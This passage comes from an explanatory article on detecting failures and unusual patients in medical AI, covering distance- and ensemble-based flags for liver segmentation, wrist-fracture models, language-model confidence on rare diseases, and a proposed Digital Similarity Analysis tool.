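The results fit this explanation. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans with good outlines and 1.52 billion for test scans with bad ones. All the test scans looked extremely unusual, and the score's AUROC for finding bad outlines was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

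One remedy is to shrink the embedding first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the training scans vary most and discards the rest, including those with almost no variance. With 256 directions kept, the AUROC rose to 0.93 and the calculation took under three seconds. Woodland and colleagues also tried average pooling, which replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their mean, and UMAP, which maps the scans into fewer dimensions in a way meant to keep similar ones close together.

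Another remedy keeps all the directions but adjusts the covariance matrix. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the matrix with a much simpler one:

Σ_new = (1 − λ) Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the data. If v is 1 and λ is 0.1, a direction with no observed variance gets a variance of 0.1. A difference of 1 in that direction then adds 10 to the squared distance instead of a million.

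Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem because it needs no covariance matrix. For the first MRI model, it gave an AUROC of 0.87 on the full embedding in under a second.

### How well the distances found bad outlines

The table gives the AUROC for separating bad outlines from good ones. The "reduced" columns give the best result from several ways of shrinking the embedding. Confidence is the probability the network assigns to its chosen label, averaged over all voxels in the scan. Swin UNETR and nnU-Net are widely used segmentation networks.

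| Model | Bad outlines | Mahalanobis, full | Mahalanobis, reduced | Nearest neighbour, full | Nearest neighbour, reduced | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, Swin UNETR | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, Swin UNETR, newer data | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, nnU-Net, newer data | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, nnU-Net | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

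Nearest-neighbour distance did better than Mahalanobis distance on every full embedding. Shrinking the embedding improved Mahalanobis distance for every model, which made the two about equally good. The results for the smaller embeddings are probably optimistic, because Woodland and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the test scans. They recommend choosing the settings on separate data.

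The MRI results are also less reliable than they look. The nnU-Net's AUROC of 0.98 depends on only three good outlines, because the other 349 had Dice scores below the limit of 0.95. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.80, the best AUROC for this model fell to 0.82. When they split the scans at the median Dice score, the best Mahalanobis result was 0.62. The distances seem to detect extreme cases much better than they separate slightly better outlines from slightly worse ones.

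On CT, neither distance worked well, and even confidence reached only 0.72. At a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of the bad outlines, confidence would also have flagged 57 per cent of the good ones, or about 129 scans. The scans on which the CT model still failed may not have been unusual, because its 2,840 training scans already included stents, surgical clips and various stages of liver disease, and most of the test scans came from the same hospital as the training scans.

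A model can outline the liver well even in an unusual patient. Six of the 27 scans in the first MRI test came from one person with a large tumour and missing liver segments. All six scored very high on both distances, but the quality of their outlines varied widely.

Any score based only on the scan has this weakness, because it can't reflect whether the outline drawn on the scan is right. Joham and colleagues tested this on prostate MRI from five hospitals, using a general-purpose image network to produce the embeddings. They ranked each hospital's scans by Mahalanobis distance and measured how much error remained among the accepted scans, averaged over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking would score 0, and embeddings of whole images scored 7.3. Using only the parts of the embedding that overlapped the predicted outline improved the score to 4.0, and drawing the outline on the image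 as well improved it to 3.0. A distance based only on measurements of the outline's shape, such as its roundness, did about as well, at 2.8.

They also found that combining data from several hospitals can make an unusualness score look more useful than it is. In their prostate data, the average Dice score ranged from 0.18 at one hospital to 0.89 at another. An unusualness score that only recognised the first hospital's images would do well on the combined data, but it wouldn't help a doctor there tell which outlines to trust.

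### A deployed CT model

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested a model already in use at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It appears to be the CT model from the 2024 study, since the training set of 2,840 scans and the average Dice score of 0.97 are the same. The preprint covers 73 sites in eight countries, but 800 of the 900 patients came from the hospital's own database. The other 100 came from 69 sites in seven countries, so most sites contributed only one or two patients.

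These were routine scans with no expert outline, so doctors judged the model's outlines directly. Three readers, two of them radiologists, scored each test outline from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or less meant that at least 10 per cent of the liver's cross-sections needed editing. An outline counted as a failure if at least two readers scored it 3 or less. The model failed on 13 of the 400 internal test scans and five of the 100 external ones. The most common fault was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved multiple cysts or tumours, a distended stomach, or an earlier procedure to block blood flow to part of the liver.

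Bennett and colleagues used another 400 internal scans to set a cut-off for each of six scores. They describe all six as OOD detection methods, but none measures distance from the training data. Three use the model's final output: its confidence, its confidence after temperature scaling, and a variation called energy scoring. The other three compare the outputs of five networks.

| Score | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Good internal outlines flagged | Internal AUROC | External failures caught (of 5) | Good external outlines flagged | External AUROC |
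|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7 | 20% | 0.64 | 2 | 48% | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 | 15% | 0.55 | 0 | 40% | 0.37 |
| Temperature | 2 | 4% | 0.56 | 1 | 17% | 0.47 |
| Ensemble variation | 10 | 37% | 0.78 | 5 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 23% | 0.91 | 5 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Pairwise Surface Dice | 13 | 12% | 0.97 | 5 | 23% | 1.00 |

### Why comparing five outlines worked better

The study calls the last three methods "training-based" because they require several trained networks. No extra networks were needed here, because the deployed model already combined five, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data. A hospital with a single network would have to train more and run them all on each scan.

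The networks may disagree about an unusually large left lobe, just as the two risk curves diverged at age 95. One might include the whole lobe and another only half, even if each is confident. A single network's confidence doesn't reveal this disagreement. Averaging confidence over a whole scan also dilutes any local drop. If 0.3 per cent of the voxels lie in a missed piece of liver, and the network is 60 per cent confident there instead of 99, the scan's average confidence falls by only about 0.12 percentage points.

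Ensemble variation measures how much the five predictions differ at each voxel, and averaging it over the scan may dilute it in the same way. Pairwise Dice averages the Dice scores of all ten pairs of outlines, so it measures disagreement relative to the size of the organ. Zenk and colleagues had found that it consistently outperformed the other methods, including a Mahalanobis distance, in a benchmark covering brain and kidney tumours, hearts, prostates and lungs.

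Bennett and colleagues introduced Pairwise Surface Dice (the preprint writes "DSC", for Dice similarity coefficient), which compares the surfaces of the outlines instead of their volumes:

U = 1 − (1/10) Σ_{i<j} S(A_i, A_j)

S(A_i, A_j) is the share of points on the two surfaces that lie within 2 mm of the other surface. The sum covers all ten pairs, and a higher U means more disagreement.

The surface version is better at distinguishing harmless differences from serious ones. In the earlier example, an outline that left out a 60 ml piece of a 1,500 ml liver had a Dice score of 0.98. If we treat the liver as a sphere, an outline 1 mm too large all the way round would score almost the same. But its surface score would be 1, because every point is within the 2 mm tolerance, while the missing piece would lower the surface score. A surgeon would probably accept the slightly large outline and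 redraw the one with the missing piece.

The results are impressive, but the two test sets contained only 18 failures. A method that missed 15 per cent of failures would still catch all 18 about 5 per cent of the time. The preprint gives a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the share caught, but this comes from resampling the same cases, which cannot produce a miss when the original sample had none. Pairwise Surface Dice had a significantly higher AUROC than ordinary pairwise Dice, but it did not catch significantly more failures. The researchers who tested the method also invented it.

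The test failures were probably also easier to detect than those used to set the cut-offs, because the majority vote left mainly the obvious ones. A single radiologist had labelled the first set and found 52 failures, or 13 per cent. The same radiologist would have failed 10 per cent of the internal test outlines and 12 per cent of the external ones, but the majority vote reduced these to 3 and 5 per cent. For Pairwise Surface Dice, the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged was 0.64 on the first set and rose to 0.88 and 0.77 on the test sets, although a method normally does best on the data used to tune it.

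Comparing outlines also fails if all the networks make the same mistake. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of networks that outline many structures on CT and MRI, found that disagreement between five networks detected bad outlines from outside sources with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. But those figures exclude structures that the model missed entirely, 75 for one design and 88 for another. Disagreement could not detect any of these because there was no outline to compare.

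### Setting a cut-off with few failures

To turn a score into a flag, a hospital needs a cut-off. Bennett and colleagues chose the one with the highest Youden's J, the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged. Calculating it requires examples of failures, which become scarce as a model improves. A radiologist had to check 400 outlines to find 52 failures. At the internal test set's failure rate of 3 per cent, the radiologist would have to check about 1,600 to find that many, and at 1 per cent, 5,200.

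The hospital may have to repeat this work whenever it updates the model. The cut-off for Pairwise Surface Dice was 0.0033, so the method flagged a scan if, on average, more than 0.33% of the surface points lay outside the tolerance. If new networks agreed more closely with one another, a bad outline might score 0.002 and pass. They might also disagree more on ordinary scans and produce many false flags.

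A cut-off can work less well in a new setting even if the model stays the same. The cut-off that flagged 12 per cent of good outlines in the internal test flagged 23 per cent in the external one, although the AUROC was slightly higher there. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), on monitoring surgical video segmentation, therefore evaluates the ranking and the cut-off separately and sets different cut-offs for different levels of image degradation.

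Youden's J also makes an implicit trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. In the internal test set, missing one of the 13 failures lowers J about as much as flagging 30 more of the 387 good outlines. That might be sensible before radiotherapy, when a bad outline could direct radiation at the wrong tissue, but it might not be for a research project that only needs the average liver volume of thousands of patients.

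For Pairwise Surface Dice, the chosen cut-off flagged about 59 of the 400 internal scans, 13 of them correctly. It flagged about 27 of the 100 external scans, five of them correctly. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar burden for outlines of the hippocampus, a small brain structure. Staff would need to inspect about 35 out of 100 scans to find 15 failures. Whether this saves time depends on how long staff take to check and correct a flagged outline compared with drawing one by hand.

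A hospital could avoid the search for failures by flagging only as many scans as its staff have time to check. In *IMPACT-Seg*, reviewing the most uncertain 20 per cent of structures caught 75 per cent of failures for one design and 81 per cent for the other, while reviewing a random 20 per cent would have caught about a fifth. But a hospital that set its cut-off this way would still have to check some of the unflagged scans to learn how many failures it was missing.

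### Wrist fractures that look like normal wrists

An earlier study of wrist X-rays shows a problem that a better cut-off would not fix. In *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1,946 ordinary cases from a Finnish hospital. They tested it on 207 more ordinary cases and on 105 hard ones, in which doctors had needed a CT scan to decide whether the wrist was broken. The AUROC for detecting fractures was 0.99 on the ordinary cases and 0.84 on the hard ones. The model found 97 per cent of the fractures in the ordinary cases but only 12 of the 20 in the hard ones. The AUROC for both groups combined was 0.97, which would have hidden the poor performance on hard cases.

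The researchers then tested whether disagreement among nine networks could distinguish the hard cases from the ordinary ones. The AUROC was only 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.68). They had not pretrained these networks on everyday photographs, which may have made them weaker than the main model, but smaller groups of networks did no better.

This result does not necessarily contradict the liver results, because the two studies tested different things. Bennett and colleagues tried to detect wrong outputs, while the aim of the wrist experiment was to detect difficult cases, most of which the model got right. Based on the published figures, the model was wrong in about 14 per cent of the hard cases and 7 per cent of the ordinary ones. Even a detector that flagged every error and nothing else would have separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.54. The result is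 therefore weak evidence about whether disagreement could have caught the model's mistakes, and better evidence that the hard cases did not look unusual to the networks.

The two radiologists who read the same X-rays each found only eight of the 20 fractures. Some of the fractures the model missed were not visible on the X-ray, so those wrists looked much like the healthy ones in the training data. A rarity score cannot flag such fractures, just as it cannot flag myocarditis that looks like a heart attack.

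Doctors usually order a CT scan for such patients because the examination makes them strongly suspect a fracture, even though the X-ray looks normal. A clinic that used the model would still need to let doctors order a CT scan based on the examination, even if the model classified the X-ray as normal and no flag appeared.

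## Language models facing unusual presentations and ultra-rare diseases

The models described so far take measurements or images, and their developers usually have training cases to compare a new patient with. A large language model takes text, and is trained on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A doctor can describe a patient to it and ask which diseases might fit. It isn't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, so it can suggest diseases that no hospital classifier covers. But it is much harder to tell whether a patient is unlike the cases in its training data.

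### Why the usual scores don't work

Companies that build language models rarely disclose their training text. Without it, nobody outside the company can compute an average case, a covariance matrix or the distance to the nearest training example. Embeddings could partly replace the text, but *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* notes that commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not give users access to embeddings or token probabilities. Even the full text might not show whether a patient falls outside the training data, because a disease could appear in thousands of documents, most of them lists of symptoms, without a single patient like the one in the clinic.

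If token probabilities are available, one possible rarity score is how improbable the model finds the patient's description. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If a phrase has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, its perplexity is 100.

Perplexity reflects wording as well as medicine. The note "pt c/o singultus x3d" may be far less probable than "the patient has had hiccups for three days", though they mean the same thing. An unusual finding can also barely change the perplexity of a long description. In a 300-token description with an average −log P of 2, replacing one ordinary word with "hiccups" might raise that token's value from 2 to 9. The average would rise only to about 2.02, and the perplexity from 7.4 to 7.6.

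Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used perplexity to judge proposed diagnoses instead of patients. They gave a small language model the descriptions from 392 published case reports and measured the perplexity of diagnoses that older models had suggested. Median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for incorrect ones, but it distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.67. The wording of a diagnosis also affected its score. In one case, doctors accepted "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" (perplexity 9.0) as a match for the published diagnosis, "soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma" (12.2).

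For ultra-rare diseases, a model can assign higher probabilities to its wrong diagnoses than to its correct ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* tested whether average token probability could distinguish Qwen2.5-VL-32B's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. The AUROC for this open model was 0.79 for less rare diseases and 0.36 for ultra-rare ones, where 0.5 is chance. A hospital that used this score to decide when to abstain would tend to keep the wrong answers for ultra-rare diseases.

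### Asking the model to rate the patient

A user can also ask the model how unusual the patient is. In 2024, a team in Montreal used this idea to adapt the atypicality method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues to models that return only text. In one prompt, the team asked the model to rate the whole situation in a medical question from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (very typical), then give its answer and its confidence. In another, they asked it to rate each symptom and sign separately. Unlike rarity scores, these ratings are higher for more typical presentations.

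The researchers then adjusted the confidence:

C_new = C · (1/K) Σ exp(A_k − 1)

where C is the stated confidence, A_k is the k-th rating and K is the number of ratings. If the model is 90 per cent confident and rates the situation 0.5, the multiplier is 0.61 and the new confidence is 55 per cent. A rating of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, and a rating of 0 reduces it to 37 per cent of its original value. The formula can never raise confidence, and it has no coefficients to fit to cases with known answers.

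The team tested four models on 1,272 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exams; 2,816 from MedMCQA, which is based on Indian medical entrance exams; and 500 from PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The table gives the MedQA results for the prompt that asked for a rating of the whole situation. ECE is expected calibration error, and AUROC here measures how well right answers were separated from wrong ones.

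| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, adjusted | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.351 | 0.084 | 0.553 | 0.530 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.331 | 0.124 | 0.613 | 0.547 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.369 | 0.105 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.670 | 0.693 |

Calibration error fell by a reported average of about 60 per cent. But the adjusted confidence was usually worse than the stated confidence at finding mistakes, with a lower AUROC in nine of 12 comparisons across the three datasets. Rating each symptom separately raised the AUROC in eight of 12 comparisons but usually improved calibration less. With that prompt, Gemini's accuracy on MedMCQA was 39 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with the plain prompt.

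Much of the gain in calibration could have come from lowering every confidence by the same proportion. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 53 per cent of the MedQA questions correctly, and its average confidence must have been about 88 per cent if it was overconfident throughout. Multiplying every confidence by 0.6 would lower the average to about 53 per cent without using any information about which questions were unusual. The study did not compare its method with a uniform cut.

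The ratings did not predict error well. When the team sorted GPT-3.5's answers by rating, neither accuracy nor calibration error followed a consistent pattern, whereas in the original atypicality study both got worse on more unusual inputs. The ratings probably capture something different from that study's measure of atypicality. A model may rate a heart attack with hiccups as highly atypical because its training data included many warnings about such cases, and get the diagnosis right for the same reason.

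Newer models still make many mistakes on uncommon patients. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) cut off reports of uncommon cases partway through and asked models for the next step, such as a test or a referral. Qwen3.6-27B was right 55 per cent of the time before training on similar decisions and 67 per cent afterwards, as marked by another language model. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better at rating how unusual a patient is.

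### RareAlert: a rare disease is a different target

*RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates the chance that a patient has any rare disease, using only what a doctor knows at the first visit. Its inputs are demographic details, medical history and physical examination findings, with no laboratory tests or scans. A high score should prompt the doctor to consider genetic tests or a specialist referral.

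To build RareAlert, the researchers had ten language models read each case and score its risk from 0 to 100. They trained a machine-learning model to combine the ten scores, then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers, to reproduce the combined score. On a held-out fifth of the 158,666 cases, RareAlert had an AUROC of 0.917. Averaging the ten models' scores gave 0.909, so RareAlert's main advantage may be that a clinic needs to run only one small model.

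At the chosen cut-off, RareAlert caught 77.8 per cent of patients with rare diseases and wrongly flagged 6.5 per cent of the others. About 24 per cent of the patients had a rare disease, a far higher share than a family doctor would see. If 200 of 10,000 patients had a rare disease, the system would flag about 156 of them and 637 others, so about one flag in five would be correct.

How the team collected the cases may also have made the task easier. They searched for published reports on every disease in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and took the other cases from a Boston hospital's records. The paper doesn't report how many of the rare and common cases came from each source. If most rare cases came from journals and most common ones from hospital notes, a model could separate them partly by writing style. Style probably doesn't explain the whole result, because another language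 model had put all the cases into a standard format, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.896 without training on the labels. A test in ordinary clinics would help, but the paper describes an external validation without giving its results.

RareAlert addresses the first of the three meanings of "rare", a disease that few people have. Its training data included about 31,000 rare cases, so a typical patient with neurofibromatosis type 1 should get a high score because the pattern is familiar. The man with hiccups and a heart attack should get a low score because heart attacks are common, however unusual his symptoms are for the model. A patient with a rare disease unlike any in the training data might also get a low score. A clinic using RareAlert would therefore still need a separate way to tell when RareAlert was unreliable.

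### Accuracy by prevalence

*One Score, Two Decisions* measured how much worse language models do as diseases become rarer, and whether a flag can make up for the decline. A team led from the University of Glasgow drew 2,000 records from a public collection of 10,374 patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Each record lists the patient's findings in standard terms, such as "seizures" or "short stature". The researchers used prevalence data from Orphanet to group the diseases as ultra-rare (affecting fewer than one person in 100,000), less rare, or of unknown prevalence. Each language model received the list of findings and returned up to five possible diseases, with its confidence in each.

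The table shows how often each system ranked the right answer first.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| The team's matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
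| Exomiser (ranks genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% |

A hospital could run the eight small models on its own computers. The three DeepSeek configurations, which the study calls "frontier" models, all come from one company, so they may not represent the best models available. The gain from reasoning is also smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on gave a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the other 90 were harder cases. Among patients for whom it gave usable answers both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

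The last two systems in the table, a matching program and Exomiser, are not language models. The matching program compares the patient's findings with profiles of 8,553 genetic diseases and gives more weight to findings that occur in few of them. Exomiser, which is already in clinical use, ranks genes in a similar way. Given the same information, the matching program did far better than the small language models on ultra-rare diseases, so the findings did contain useful clues.

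The size of the drop depends on whether one counts patients or diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone supplies about a third of the less rare cases in the full collection, and language models often recognise it. Counted by patient, the small models' accuracy was roughly 9 to 25 times lower on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones. The gap shrank to two to six times when each disease was counted once, because accuracy on less rare diseases fell to about 10 per cent. Accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stayed below 5 per cent either way.

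The study could not fully separate the effect of a disease's prevalence from the effect of how well known it is. The researchers used the number of cases of each disease in the collection as a rough substitute for its number of mentions in the training text. When they compared diseases with equal numbers of cases, 95 per cent of the difference in accuracy between the groups remained. However, the paper cites another benchmark, RareArena, on which accuracy did not decline with prevalence and differences were attributed to how often medical literature mentions each disease. That would fit the idea that models fail on unfamiliar diseases, whether or not those diseases are rare in the population.

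### A ceiling on what any flag can achieve

A flag can decide which diagnoses a doctor should trust, but it can't make a wrong diagnosis right. Suppose a system ranks the right disease first for a share p of N patients, and endorses its first diagnosis for a share c of them. It has pN correct diagnoses in total and endorses cN, so the number of correct endorsements can't exceed either figure. Dividing by cN gives

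selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the eight small models on ultra-rare diseases, at 4.6 per cent. It would diagnose 46 of 1,000 such patients correctly. If a hospital accepted 100 of those 1,000 diagnoses, even with a perfect flag it would accept the 46 correct ones and 54 wrong ones. Selective accuracy at 10 per cent coverage therefore can't exceed 46 per cent. For the other small models, the ceiling is between 7 and 43 per cent.

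This limit applies to a rarity score, stated confidence or any other method that only selects among existing answers. To reach 50 per cent accuracy at 10 per cent coverage, a model must rank the right disease first for at least 5 per cent of patients. All three DeepSeek configurations do so, as do two of the five medical models. A hospital could also endorse fewer diagnoses, or count a case as a success if the right disease is anywhere in the top five. Under the top-five standard, Llama's p rises to 8.4 per cent and its ceiling to 84 per cent, and four of the eight small models reach the 5 per cent minimum.

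The ceiling also explains how a flag with an excellent AUROC can be nearly useless. The stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-32B separated its right and wrong ultra-rare diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.905, but the model was right for only 4.3 per cent of these patients. Among the 16 per cent of cases in which it was most confident, only 16 per cent of its diagnoses were correct. Even a perfect flag selecting the same number of cases could have reached only 27 per cent.

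Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a real flag will reach the target. At 2 to 3 per cent coverage, Llama's ceiling is 100 per cent, but selecting cases by its stated confidence produced a group in which only about 11 per cent of diagnoses were correct.

Stated confidence worked much better for the DeepSeek models. When the team resolved ties in the models' favour, about 69 to 79 per cent of the selected diagnoses were correct at 10 per cent coverage. With random tie-breaking, only one of the three configurations still met the 50 per cent target.

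### Is the first diagnosis right, or does any diagnosis fit?

A doctor may want to know whether the first disease on a list is correct, or whether the right disease is on the list at all. Many ranking systems use the top score for both purposes. The Glasgow team argue that the two questions call for different measures, because each score can contain a part that is the same for every candidate:

s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

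Here s is the score of disease d for patient x, b is the shared part, and r is specific to the disease. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes b:

s₁ − s₂ = r₁ − r₂

In the matching program, each matched finding adds to a disease's score, so a patient with a long record tends to get high scores for many diseases. Suppose the top two scores are 60 and 59 for a patient with 25 findings, and 30 and 24 for a patient with ten. The gap between the top two scores is a more sensible guide here than the top score to which patient's diagnosis is more reliable, because the first patient's top two diseases are almost tied.

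Suppose another patient with ten findings has top scores of 8 and 2. The gap is again 6, but both scores are low for a record of that length, which suggests that nothing in the catalogue fits. Keeping only the gap discards this information, as happened in the earlier example of a skin photograph that fitted both eczema and psoriasis badly.

The team could not test this second use on the rare-disease records, because the right disease was always in the catalogue. They therefore used a program that searches 5,183 research abstracts for evidence about 300 scientific claims, and removed abstracts at random so that some claims had no relevant abstract left. With a quarter removed, the gap predicted whether the first result was relevant better than the top score did (AUROC 0.833 against 0.753), but the top score was better at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained (0.717 against 0.680).

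A second test matched disease names in text to entries in a medical dictionary. When the scores were on a fixed scale, the top score was again the better sign that the right entry was missing. With a word-matching score, which tends to be higher for queries with distinctive words, the gap did better (AUROC 0.721 against 0.657 with a quarter of the entries removed), contrary to the team's prediction. Correcting the top score for the words in the query worked best, with an AUROC of 0.767. A hospital therefore can't assume that a raw top score will show when a disease is missing.

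### Endorsing the widest gaps

The team tested the gap between the first two genes on Exomiser, using only the patients' findings. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3 per cent of the 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, and for 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 17.7 to 42.7) of the tenth with the widest gap. That is about 27 correct genes among 94 patients, compared with 12 or 13 among 94 patients picked at random. Selecting patients by the gap more than doubled accuracy, but the top-ranked gene was still wrong for about seven in ten of those selected.

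The top score was useless for this purpose. The cut-off for the highest-scoring tenth of patients fell within a block of 228 patients with the same score, so between 0 and 4.3 per cent of the selected genes were correct, depending on which of the tied patients were included. This result applies only to rankings based on findings alone. In practice, Exomiser can also use the patient's genetic variants, which could break such ties.

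The gap seemed to work even better with the team's matching program. Among the tenth of patients with ultra-rare diseases who had the widest gaps, the program's first diagnosis was correct for 81.0 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent among the tenth with the highest top scores.

That 81 per cent may be far too optimistic, because many disease profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. The team had already removed findings from the correct disease's profile if their only source was the patient's own publication. When they removed every finding that the publication supported, even alongside other sources, the program's overall accuracy fell from 25.6 to 5.2 per cent, and its accuracy among patients with the widest gaps fell to 12.3 per cent. The stricter rule probably removes too much. On 243 ultra-rare patients from three other collections, the program was right for 23.0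 per cent, with accuracy ranging from 0 to 54 per cent across collections. Selecting patients by gap made the program 2.4 to 3.3 times as accurate throughout the range between the two rules.

None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings had a gap wide enough for an endorsement, compared with about a quarter of those with more than 15. Yet the program ranked the right disease first for 19.4 per cent of the patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0 per cent for those with eight to 11. People at a first appointment often have few recorded findings, so the flag would mostly help patients whom specialists had already examined in detail.

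Wrong endorsements can also affect a patient's family. Across all prevalence groups, 58 of the 200 endorsed diagnoses were wrong. Fifteen of these were near misses, for which the suggested genetic test might still have found the cause. But in seven of the 15, the program had confused a dominant disease with a recessive one, so relatives could get the wrong advice about their own risk.

The team propose still showing doctors the list of possible diseases when the system doesn't endorse the first one. This avoids hiding useful suggestions, but a missing endorsement may still influence a doctor. *One Score, Two Decisions* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output than when they had no model, apparently because they took the lack of output as a sign that nothing was wrong.

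### Why the scores alone can't settle the choice

The Glasgow team prove that a hospital cannot, in general, use past patients' scores to choose between the gap and the top score unless it knows which diagnoses were correct.

An invented example with four patients shows why. Two have high top scores, one with a wide gap and one with a narrow gap. The other two have low top scores, again one with each kind of gap. The hospital wants to endorse two diagnoses. If the two with wide gaps are correct, selecting by gap gives 100 per cent accuracy and selecting by top score gives 50 per cent. If the two with high top scores are correct, the results are reversed. The scores and the system's overall accuracy are the same in both situations, so the hospital could not work out from the scores which situation it was in.

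The units of the scores can matter just as much. LIRICAL, another diagnostic tool, reports both a likelihood ratio and a probability for each disease, and the two give the same ranking. The gap's AUROC for finding correct diagnoses was 0.056 higher than the top score's when measured on likelihood ratios, but 0.281 lower when measured on probabilities. If two diseases have likelihood ratios of a billion and a trillion, both probabilities can be so close to 1 that the gap almost disappears.

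The hospital therefore needs patients with confirmed diagnoses, and for ultra-rare diseases it may never have enough. The team estimate that it would need about 26,600 ultra-rare patients to certify 80 per cent accuracy at 10 per cent coverage. The full public collection has 4,780, spread over 291 diseases. Patients with the same disease also tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. A hospital will also keep seeing diseases that none of its earlier patients had, and when the team tested a certification method on diseases missing from its calibration data, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11 to 44 per cent of trials.

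## Digital Similarity Analysis: a proposal to check each patient before a device is used

A hospital that buys an AI device for reading scans usually can't compare its patients with the device's training data, because manufacturers keep those data private. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposed Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA), a tool that would make the comparison without releasing the data. Kev Coleman runs the Health Care AI Initiative at the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, which published the paper in May 2026. DSA would compare each patient's image with the images used to train and test a device. If the image were an outlier, DSA would warn the physician before the device ran.

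COMPOSER already checks each patient before it gives a sepsis score, but its check is built into that one model. DSA would be a standard product that manufacturers or outside vendors could offer for many devices, and using it would be voluntary. DSA is still a proposal, and Coleman's paper reports no trial of it.

### The score and the warning

A hospital would upload a patient's image to the manufacturer or to a secure cloud service, which would compute a score from four parts:

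- how similar the image is to the training collection as a whole
- what share of the training images are highly similar to it
- how similar it is to the testing collection as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single testing image

After a warning, the physician could choose not to use the device, to use it but seek separate confirmation of its output, or to use it and trust the output less. The paper does not suggest how much less. If the device reports a 90 per cent chance of cancer, the physician can't determine from the warning alone whether to read that as 80 per cent or 50 per cent.

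Coleman wants similarity to the testing data to count for more than similarity to the training data, though he gives no exact weights. One reason is that the manufacturer used the testing images to check the device's answers. The other is that a training image's effect on the device depends on technical settings that only the manufacturer knows, such as how many times the training program went through the data. The second reason is weak if the manufacturer runs DSA itself, which the paper allows.

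The first reason is better, because if a patient is unlike every testing image, there is no direct evidence that the device works for them. But a close match is reassuring only if the device read the matching image correctly, and none of the four parts takes this into account. Suppose the device was right on 95 per cent of all testing images but on only 12 of the 20 most similar to a new patient's image. DSA would treat the close matches as reassuring, when they are a reason for caution. A manufacturer has the results for every testing image, so it could easily add them to the score.

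The second part of the score, the share of training images that resemble the patient's, depends on the size of the training set. If 200 of 2,000 images are similar, the share is 10 per cent, and if 200 of two million are, it is 0.01 per cent, even though the device had 200 similar examples to learn from in both cases. The fourth part tends to rise with the size of the testing collection, because more images give more chances of a close match. A threshold that suits one device may therefore not suit another.

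### The case against three alternatives

The Paragon Health Institute paper argues that DSA would be better than certification by an independent body, a review of the training data, or a physician's judgement of whether those data suit the patient.

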